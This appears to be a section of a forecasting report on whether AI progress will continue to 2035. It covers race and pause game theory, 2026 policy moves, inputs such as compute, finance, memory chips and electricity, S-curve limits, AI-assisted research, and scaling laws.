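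Opinions differ on how decisive the advantage would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, could find an enemy's submarines or build a perfect missile defence. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even such a system, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. If these sceptics are right, a state could fall behind for a while and survive.

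The high cost of entry currently makes restraint easier. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, but very few organisations can pay for a frontier training run. The supply chain is narrower still. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. The United States used this bottleneck in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A government could use the same bottleneck to slow everyone's progress, including its own.

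Both advantages will probably erode. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, and Rendall and colleagues expect that widely accessible hardware will eventually be enough for superintelligence. Open-weight models, whose trained numbers anyone can download, also weaken restraint, because a government that stops the next release still cannot recall copies of the last one. Outsiders can adapt those copies with little compute, although training a stronger model from scratch still takes a great deal.

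Training a large AI system is harder to detect than running a nuclear reactor but easier to detect than developing germ weapons. A large data centre needs so much power and cooling that it is hard to hide, but its purpose is easier to conceal. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI system may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would therefore need access to the chips or the company's records, and rival governments would have to accept the inspections.

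By this checklist, a pause of a few years on the largest training runs is conceivable if the United States, China and the chip makers' home governments all agree. A ban lasting decades looks much harder to maintain, because hardware would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. A pause by one company or one country would have the least effect.

### When racing stops paying

Critics of a ban often say that each state would gain by cheating whatever the others did. Grace uses a simple game to show when that is true. Two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit but takes ten from the other player if the other doesn't build. Each player does better by building whatever the other does, gaining nine units instead of none if the other abstains and losing one instead of ten if the other builds. So both build, and each ends up one unit worse off than if neither had.

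Now suppose that building has a probability *p* of destroying everything, whether one player builds or both, and that each player would then lose ten. Building alone is worth −1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 9 − 20*p*. Joint abstention is worth zero, so neither player gains by breaking a mutual pause once *p* exceeds 45%. If the rival is already building, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and abstaining is worth −10, so joining is better unless *p* exceeds 90%. At 50%, the figure Grace uses, each player does best by doing what the other does.

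She made up these payoffs, and the loss from extinction would surely be more than ten times the cost of building. If the loss is 100 units instead of ten, a mutual pause becomes stable once the risk exceeds about 8%. But the 90% threshold stays the same, because the disaster strikes both players whichever of them causes it. A worse disaster therefore makes a shared pause easier to keep, but gives a player no reason to stop alone unless a second builder makes the disaster more likely.

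Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result with a fuller model of two states. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary four things: the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. Near-equal rivals are the most likely to race. If the cost of losing control is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest. In intermediate cases, both may prefer a mutual pause but not trust each other to keep it, or the leader may pause while the trailing state races.

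Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but they concede that the room for one "currently appears limited". They argue that this room is growing because people increasingly fear a loss of control. Much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, which show what researchers and voters fear, not what governments would give up. Still, in the model, self-interest favours racing only under some beliefs about the danger and the prize, and those beliefs can change.

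### Attempts to stop, and refusals

Many people have signed calls for restraint in AI development, but these calls have so far had little effect on developers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Over 30,000 people signed its letter, but no leading developer paused. In October 2025 the institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI. According to Roussel and colleagues, polling found that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

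The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The objection is fair if China ignores an American ban, but it is much weaker against a treaty that binds both countries.

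Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it is pending in Congress. According to Reason magazine in November 2026, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that President Donald Trump did not mind guardrails on AI, provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. Taken at face value, this is the position of the player in Grace's game who copies the other player. Grace argued in 2022 that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is well placed to propose that both slow down. But competition with China may not be the only obstacle to restraint. Bloomberg reported later the same month that Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form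 of robust regulation".

None of this makes a binding pause likely soon, but small yearly chances add up. If a pause has a 2% chance of beginning in any given year, the chance that one begins in the nine years from 2027 to 2035 is about 17%, while a planner who calls progress inevitable assumes it is zero.

### How belief in a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it can make rivals insecure enough to start. Sociologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the standard example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money.

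The atomic bomb is a similar case. Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, although Germany never came close to building one. The Americans built theirs even though Germany had largely given up the effort.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written for Transformer by one of his co-authors, gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a Californian safety bill warned that it would let China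 take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes similar arguments against regulation in Congress, where Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it.

The evidence about China is more mixed than the word "fiction" suggests. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, Beijing has not tried to gather the country's compute into one project. But several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions exploring paths towards it. A secret programme would also not appear in a published plan. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

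American belief in a race with China could still push China into one. If American officials believe they are in a race, they loosen safety rules and restrict exports. Chinese officials then see a rival trying to pull ahead and hold China back, and those who favour caution lose influence. China speeds up, which seems to prove the Americans right. Transformer's account of a 2025 conference in Shanghai hints at this. Just as the conference was held, the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark is thin evidence, but both sides could act this way without being irrational.

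Belief alone can't sustain an AI race, though, because the race also needs methods that work, while a bank run needs only frightened customers. Competition would also continue if everyone stopped talking about China. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) places the real race to AGI among companies based mostly in the United States. This matters for policy because a single government can impose the same rule on all the companies in its territory, so none loses ground to the others by obeying it.

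### "If we don't, someone else will"

People who build AI often use competition to justify their work. In his newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely reports that people inside AI laboratories reason that AGI is too useful not to build, and that if they don't build it, someone less responsible will.

This resembles an ancient fallacy, the idle argument, which Cicero discusses in *On Fate*. If fate has already settled whether you will recover from an illness, the argument goes, the outcome will be the same whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover by calling the doctor, in which case the call helps cause the recovery. Likewise, if AGI arrives because companies work on it, they cannot cite its arrival as proof that their work made no difference.

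The laboratories' version is better than the idle argument because it includes another cause that would produce the same result. If four other companies are close behind, one company's withdrawal may change little. The effect depends on the number of competitors. Suppose each developer working alone would take ten years on average to build a system, and is equally likely to succeed at any moment until it does. With five independent developers, the first success comes after two years on average. If one withdraws, the average rises to two and a half years, a delay of six months. With two developers, the average is five years, and one withdrawal doubles it to ten.

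The real delay would be shorter if the company's engineers and investors moved to its rivals, and longer if its withdrawal persuaded a government to act or removed the competitor that the others were hurrying to beat. Grace also objects to how loosely people use "we" in such arguments, because a strategy that is useless for one laboratory, or for the United States, may be available to China, to a chip maker or to several laboratories together.

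By saying "less responsibly", the company also assumes that it matters who builds AGI first. Otherwise it would have no public-spirited reason for taking part. But if it does matter, then choices affect the result, and the company has to show that it is more careful and that joining the race will not make everyone less careful.

Even if an actor is right that others would do the same work in its place, that does not show that its conduct is permissible. A dealer who sells stolen goods is not innocent because another dealer would have bought them. But forecasters mainly need to know whether one actor's restraint would change the outcome, and that varies by actor. The fifth-best AI laboratory can say with some justification that the others would carry on without it, but ASML cannot say the same because nobody else makes its machines.

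## Checking whether the growth behind AI progress can continue

Competition explains why companies want better AI systems, but the continuation claim, that capabilities will keep rising, also depends on whether developers can keep obtaining money, chips, electricity, data, researchers and better algorithms. Most of these inputs have grown very fast since 2020. Some cannot grow as fast for another ten years, so anyone forecasting AI progress to 2035 has to consider what happens when their growth slows.

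### What developers need more of each year

The rates in this table for training costs, chip sales and computing power per dollar come from *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of measurements that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November.

| Input | Recent growth | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5 times a year | Investors and lenders stop covering the bills |
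| Total computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023 | Shortages of memory and other parts |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times a year | Dearer parts, slower improvement in chips |
| Power needed to train a frontier model | About 2 times a year | Grid connections, local opposition |
| Public text written by people | Close to a fixed stock | Developers use all of it |
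| Efficiency of algorithms and data | Perhaps 3 to 10 times a year | Too little compute for experiments |
| Staff at OpenAI and at Anthropic | Roughly 1.7 and 3 times a year | Too few qualified people |

Since 2020, the compute that developers use to train frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Bigger budgets account for about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiplications. This estimate assumes that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year. Together, these rates would increase compute about 5.2 times a year, which is close to the measured rate.

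Spending is also the hardest input to keep multiplying. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies will put nearly $700 billion into capital projects this year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's output. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than this total by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but they can't do that for long. If the two companies started with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

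From then on they could grow only as fast as the supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require the world to more than double its AI investment each year, even as chips improve. Doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 gives $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. By 2032 it gives $32 trillion, nearly a third of today's output, which only an economy that AI was already transforming could pay for.

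An earlier Epoch AI study, commissioned by Google DeepMind and described in the *Epoch impact report 2025*, was more optimistic. It examined possible bottlenecks up to 2030 and found that developers could probably overcome each of them. The two findings are compatible, because investment could stay on trend until about 2030 and then fall behind. Investment staying on trend until then would support a three-year forecast but would not help much with one for 2035.

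Lenders have been willing so far. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that programme, most of it secured on chips and buildings that Anthropic will rent. Two suppliers, Broadcom and Google, promised to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying rent. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But the cloud companies are running out of their own cash to invest. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that capital spending at five of them was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. More of the money will therefore have to come from outside lenders and investors, who can refuse to provide it.

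AI chips are in short supply now, mainly because of memory. Each chip needs a processor, stacks of very fast memory and a package that joins them. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* finds that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. They can get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they already buy nearly all of the memory, so getting more of it requires new factories. All three major memory suppliers are effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, and the shortage will probably last through 2027.

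The main difficulty with electricity is getting it where and when data centres need it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) calculates that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues, compared with the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025. Ostrovsky still expects supply to keep up, because power is cheap compared with chips and developers can install their own gas turbines, as xAI did when it opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, by EPRI (2026), a research body for the electricity industry, projects that data centres of all kinds will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from between 4% and 5%.

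A country can have enough power overall but too little where a developer wants to build. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* describes the American bottlenecks as regional, because data centres are built faster than power lines. About a third of the data centres due to open within the year may open late or never, according to research cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

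The International Energy Agency's projection implies that AI compute will grow much more slowly than it has recently. The agency expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. At those rates, the compute in use could grow about 1.7 times a year, whereas the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Either the agency's projection is too low or the growth of compute is about to slow considerably.

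Human writing is the one input with a known stock. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the public text useful for training comes to about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If the trend at the time continued, models would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. This has been less of a barrier than it sounded, because developers now filter their text more carefully, generate much of it with other models and pay for practice tasks. One way to use model-generated text is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Distillation can save a lot of compute, but somebody has to train the large model first, so it does more to spread existing abilities than to create new ones.

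Algorithmic progress is the least understood input. Researchers measure it by how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives a rate of about 3 times a year from falling prices. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets only 1.6 times with the amount of data and the size of the model held fixed. These estimates partly measure different things, since only some count better data, but the evidence still gives little support for planning on any particular figure.

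### If spending stopped growing

An illustrative calculation shows how much the pace depends on spending. Effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms, with a doubling of efficiency counted as a doubling of compute. Suppose that each year spending on training grows by a factor of 2.5, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2.5 × 1.4 × 3, or 10.5, a year. If spending stays flat, it grows by a factor of 1.4 × 3, or 4.2.

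Capabilities have tended to rise by a similar step each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor, so comparing logarithms gives a fairer estimate of the change in pace. The logarithm of 4.2 is about 61% of the logarithm of 10.5, so progress would fall to about 61% of its former pace, not the 40% found by dividing 4.2 by 10.5. Growth that used to take a year would take about 20 months, and a system that planners expected in five years would arrive in a little over eight.

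The result depends heavily on the least certain number:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute, spending grows 2.5 times | Effective compute, spending flat | Pace with flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 47% |
| 3 times | 10.5 times | 4.2 times | 61% |
| 10 times | 35 times | 14 times | 74% |

People who think algorithms are improving very fast therefore have less reason to worry about a funding slump. Even if spending halved in a year, effective compute in the middle case would still grow by a factor of 2.1 (0.5 × 1.4 × 3). An investment crash could slow progress severely without stopping it.

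All of this assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same rate on a flat budget, and they probably wouldn't. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use the same scarce chips. According to Ostrovsky, the final training run takes less than a quarter of the research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, and much of the rest goes to experiments and failed attempts. Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one.

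Some inventions also become more valuable as training runs grow. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer with an older design. The same transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. Some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may therefore come from larger training runs, and that part would end if runs stopped growing. However, the experiment's runs were tiny by current standards, and capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data can produce some of the gains.

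If flat spending cut the algorithmic gain from 3 times a year to 2, effective compute would grow 2.8 times a year, at 44% of the former pace. Five years of expected progress would then take more than eleven years. That delay would matter more to a university deciding whether to open a five-year translation degree than most disagreements about the date of AGI.

### Why early growth does not reveal a ceiling

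Forecasters will find it hard to see a slowdown coming by watching the growth curve. In exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year. Logistic growth, the most common kind of S-curve, starts the same way and then levels off at a ceiling. The logistic growth rate at any moment is *r*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *r* is the starting rate, *x* the present size and *K* the ceiling. When *x* is 10% of *K*, the growth rate is still 90% of what it was at the start.

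Two quantities can both start at 1% of a ceiling and double every year at first, even though the ceiling limits only one of them.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 128% | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024% | 91% |

After three years the two curves differ by about a sixteenth, far less than the uncertainty in most measurements of AI. After seven years the exponential is more than twice the other. A planner who extrapolated the exponential has already committed the money by the time the difference is obvious.

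Kurzweil and Modis have argued for two decades about whether this growth can continue. Modis's early research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's curves, so they largely rely on the same history. As Fisher and Severini recount, Kurzweil expects the whole series of technologies to stay exponential because each one's S-curve is steeper than the last. Modis thinks the whole series may be the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil has replied that they disagree only about how long growth will take to level off. He is right, but that timing is the part of their disagreement that matters for planning.

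Modis has also had trouble locating ceilings. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and forecast a ceiling of 72% of Americans, which actual use has since passed. He had called the figure notional and warned that new data could change the curve. This was an easy case, because a share of the population can't exceed 100%. No such maximum is known for the abilities of machines, so a ceiling fitted to test scores deserves even less trust.

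S-curves are more useful for forecasting the inputs to AI progress than for capabilities, because the inputs have clearer limits. Two companies' share of the world's AI chips can't exceed 100%, and investment can't exceed world output. A forecaster who doesn't know where capabilities will level off can still be confident that spending can't double every year until 2035 unless the economy changes radically.

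Fisher and Severini suggest comparing how fast bottlenecks grow with how fast people find ways round them. They distinguish three cases:

- Stagnation: bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, and each new advance takes more time and effort.
- Steady state: innovations keep pace with bottlenecks, so progress continues at about the same rate.
- Singularity: innovations outpace bottlenecks, and each one makes the next easier.

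Each case is compatible with rapid progress today, so planners can't use the fast growth of the past few years to tell which one we are in. Evidence about the cost of research can help.

### Harder ideas and automated researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) provides the best-known evidence for growing bottlenecks. It compares the growth that research produced with the number of researchers who produced it. For computer chips, it found that doubling the density of components took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also declined in agriculture and medicine. Across the economy, it may be halving about every 13 years, according to Fisher and Severini's summary of the finding.

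Progress can continue even as research productivity falls. If productivity halves every 13 years, research effort has to grow about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. AI companies have been expanding far faster than that, so they could offset a decline several times as steep. But if their budgets stopped growing, a constant number of researchers would make slower and slower progress.

If AI systems can do AI research, research effort can grow with the supply of chips instead of the supply of people. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research.

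Whether such a process would sustain itself depends on what economists call returns to research. Suppose that doubling all the research done so far multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^*r*. If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency, so more automated researchers can run on the same chips and finish the next doubling sooner. If *r* is less than 1, each round helps less and the process dies down. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI's article on algorithmic progress. Its author thinks a shortage of compute would probably hold the process back, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%. Plans therefore need to allow for such a jump without depending on it.

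The evidence from inside the laboratories is mixed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. This measures how much they use the tools, but is weak evidence of how much they gain from them. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed an above-trend score for Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment.

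The following month one of its senior executives, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International published the interview on 29 November. An executive has reasons to sound excited, but his statement and the earlier one can both be true. If research problems became 20% harder in a year and AI made the researchers 20% more productive, AI would be essential to the year's progress, yet the rate of progress would hardly change. Bloom and his co-authors found roughly this pattern in the chip industry, where human research effort multiplied while the rate of progress stayed level.

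*TasteVal* (October 2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, tests a narrower skill, which is how well a model chooses experiments rather than how well it writes the code for them. They set eight open-ended AI research tasks and recruited 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

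This matters because a funding slump would limit compute for experiments, among other inputs, and a laboratory that chooses experiments better needs fewer chips to learn the same amount. But eight tasks are a small sample, and a laboratory's research programme includes slow and expensive experiments that nobody can put in a test. Suppose Opus 5.5 cut compute by the same factor of 2.3 on half of a laboratory's experimental work, measured by compute, and saved nothing on the rest. The laboratory would then need 0.5 + 0.5/2.3, or 72%, of its former compute. It could do about 1.4 times as much research with the same chips, which would be a large gain but well short of an explosion.

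On present evidence, AI assistance is strong enough to offset some of the rising difficulty of research. Google DeepMind's October figures, the best available check, suggest that it had not yet done more than that. If the *TasteVal* trend continued for another year, those figures would be badly out of date.

### Money and consent in 2026

The growth of AI depends on people who can withdraw their support, and in the autumn of 2026 investors, suppliers and voters all pushed back within a few weeks. Some of this pushback affects how fast developers can train models, while some mainly affects their share prices.

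The fall in share prices belongs mostly to the second kind. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. A fall like this doesn't reduce the number of chips already in data centres, but it can slow training later if companies find it harder to sell new shares or borrow.

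Anthropic's loans illustrate the size of that effect. Epoch AI reports that lenders charged 5.75% on $24 billion of Broadcom-supported debt for Anthropic's chips, and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that had no such support and a weaker claim to repayment. If the higher rate had applied to the whole $34.5 billion, the interest would have risen by less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. Higher rates from nervous lenders would therefore change little, although a project could stop if lenders refused to lend at all.

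OpenAI's losses are a more direct threat to training. Fortune reported in December that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. According to The Next Web, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. If investors stopped covering the difference, OpenAI would have to cut its costs by about half, and training and experiments would be obvious candidates.

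The industry would slow down less than OpenAI, because rivals could rent the chips it gave up. In a similar case in 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of another. A general loss of confidence would be more serious, because no rival would have the money to rent the spare chips.

The memory shortage limits training directly, because processors are useless without memory and companies can't build a new memory factory within months, however much they spend. AI developers have passed some of the shortage on to other customers. Supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the world's memory capacity, according to a forecast by the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in December. IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise about 29% in 2026. AI companies can outbid phone buyers for a while, so the shortage slows the growth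 of training without reversing it.

Local opposition also limits training, but with a delay. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a refusal that month affects compute that would have come into use around the end of 2028. Developers have that long to find another town, and they probably will if opposition stays local. But opposition to nuclear power also began with single sites, and in some countries it ended with national bans.

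### Moore's law was also a plan

People who expect AI to keep growing often point to Moore's law, the best-known example of steady technological progress. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. The industry kept fairly close to that pace for decades, through recessions and several complete changes of technique, which made the trend look like a law of nature.

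But chips improved on the schedule Moore predicted partly because the industry made his prediction a target and invested to meet it. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials, design software and testing equipment, which come from many different companies. None of them wants to finish its product long before or after the others are ready. From the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps that set out the improvements due in each future year and the problems they had to solve first. A company that expected its rivals to keep to the roadmap had to invest enough to keep up.

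Belief in Moore's law was self-fulfilling, as fear of a run on a sound bank can be, but only within physical and economic limits. Companies that believed in it could build factories, but their belief couldn't make the factories profitable or make transistors work at sizes that physics rules out. Costs rose with each generation of chips, and the number of companies making the most advanced ones fell from more than twenty in the early 2000s to three. In 2016 the industry published the last of its international roadmaps in the old form. Chips have kept improving since then, but more slowly by Moore's measure.

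The record of Moore's law is good evidence of what an industry can do while its members agree on a schedule and customers pay for it, but it doesn't show that the improvement would have continued if they had changed the plan. If the chip makers of 1985 had decided to double density every four years, density would have grown more slowly even though the physics was the same.

The growth of AI compute has the same kind of support, and a forecaster can check how far ahead the plans go. Memory makers have sold nearly everything they can produce, and the shortage is likely to last through 2027. Broadcom and two investment firms designed their lending scheme to cover more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028, according to Epoch AI. Meta's largest planned data centre should reach more than twice the capacity of today's largest by January 2028. Companies can still break contracts and cancel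 buildings, but doing so is expensive, so growth up to about 2028 is a fairly safe assumption. No contracts exist yet for 2035, so growth that far ahead depends on decisions people have not yet made.

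## Judging what current AI methods can be predicted to achieve

Even if compute keeps growing, a ministry still needs to know whether a machine will translate a treaty accurately enough for a minister to sign it. To predict this from growth in compute, a forecaster has to infer that more compute will reduce a model's error, that a smaller error will raise its benchmark scores, and that higher scores will mean more useful work. The evidence is strongest for the first inference and weakest for the last.

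### From compute to error

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Researchers measure its error by how little probability it gave to the token that came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this error to the model's size, the amount of training data and the compute used in training.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

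*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the error, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra error from the model being too small, and the third is the extra error from too little text. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

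DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts an error of 1.69 + 0.0521 + 0.2511, or about 1.99, for Gopher. Most of the avoidable error, 0.2511, comes from training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore built Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute. Its predicted error is 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or about 1.94.

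That gain raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 13.6% to 14.4%, when a perfect predictor would reach about 18.5%. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, more than seven points better than Gopher. A forecaster could not have predicted that seven-point improvement from the formula.

Making both the model and its data ten times as large takes a hundred times the compute. This lowers the error to 1.81 and roughly halves the avoidable part, from about 0.25 to 0.12. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more useful work the smaller error makes possible.

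Scaling laws are also less certain than the word "law" implies. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published an earlier scaling law that recommended spending most new compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer was supposed to make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times the data. Developers largely followed this advice until Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this correction helped as much as multiplying compute by 1.75 to 4, depending on model size.

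The corrected law is also uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their data in three ways, which roughly agreed at the scales they tested. But for a model with a trillion parameters, one method gives an optimum of 26.5 trillion training tokens and another gives 94.1 trillion. Chinchilla was a fair test of the law because it was more than four times the size of the largest model in the fit. Extrapolating by a factor of a thousand would require much more trust in the law.

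### What developers scale now

The 2022 formula describes pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers no longer follow its recipe closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the recipe minimises error only for a fixed training budget, and that companies now train small models for much longer because small models are cheaper to run.

Since late 2024, more of the gains have come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. Developers also have models write out more steps of reasoning before answering. OpenAI published charts with its o1 model in September 2024 showing that accuracy on a mathematics exam rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used, both for reinforcement learning and for reasoning before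 answering. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor.

Reinforcement learning has no formula as well tested as Chinchilla's. The best public attempt is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025), which used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. It found that performance followed an S-curve, and that the early part of a long run could predict performance at the end. But different training recipes had different ceilings. A developer can use such a curve to decide whether to finish a run, but not to predict where an untried recipe would level off.

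Forecasts of what reinforcement learning would do have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year. By August he judged that progress on software tasks was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that this faster pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

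The reasoning in that essay is sound. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, multiplying that spending by 30 increases the total by only 29%. If it takes half, the same increase makes the total more than 15 times as large. Yet the latest measurements, from November 2026, show no slowdown. Either the share is still small or better methods have made up the difference, and outsiders can't tell which.

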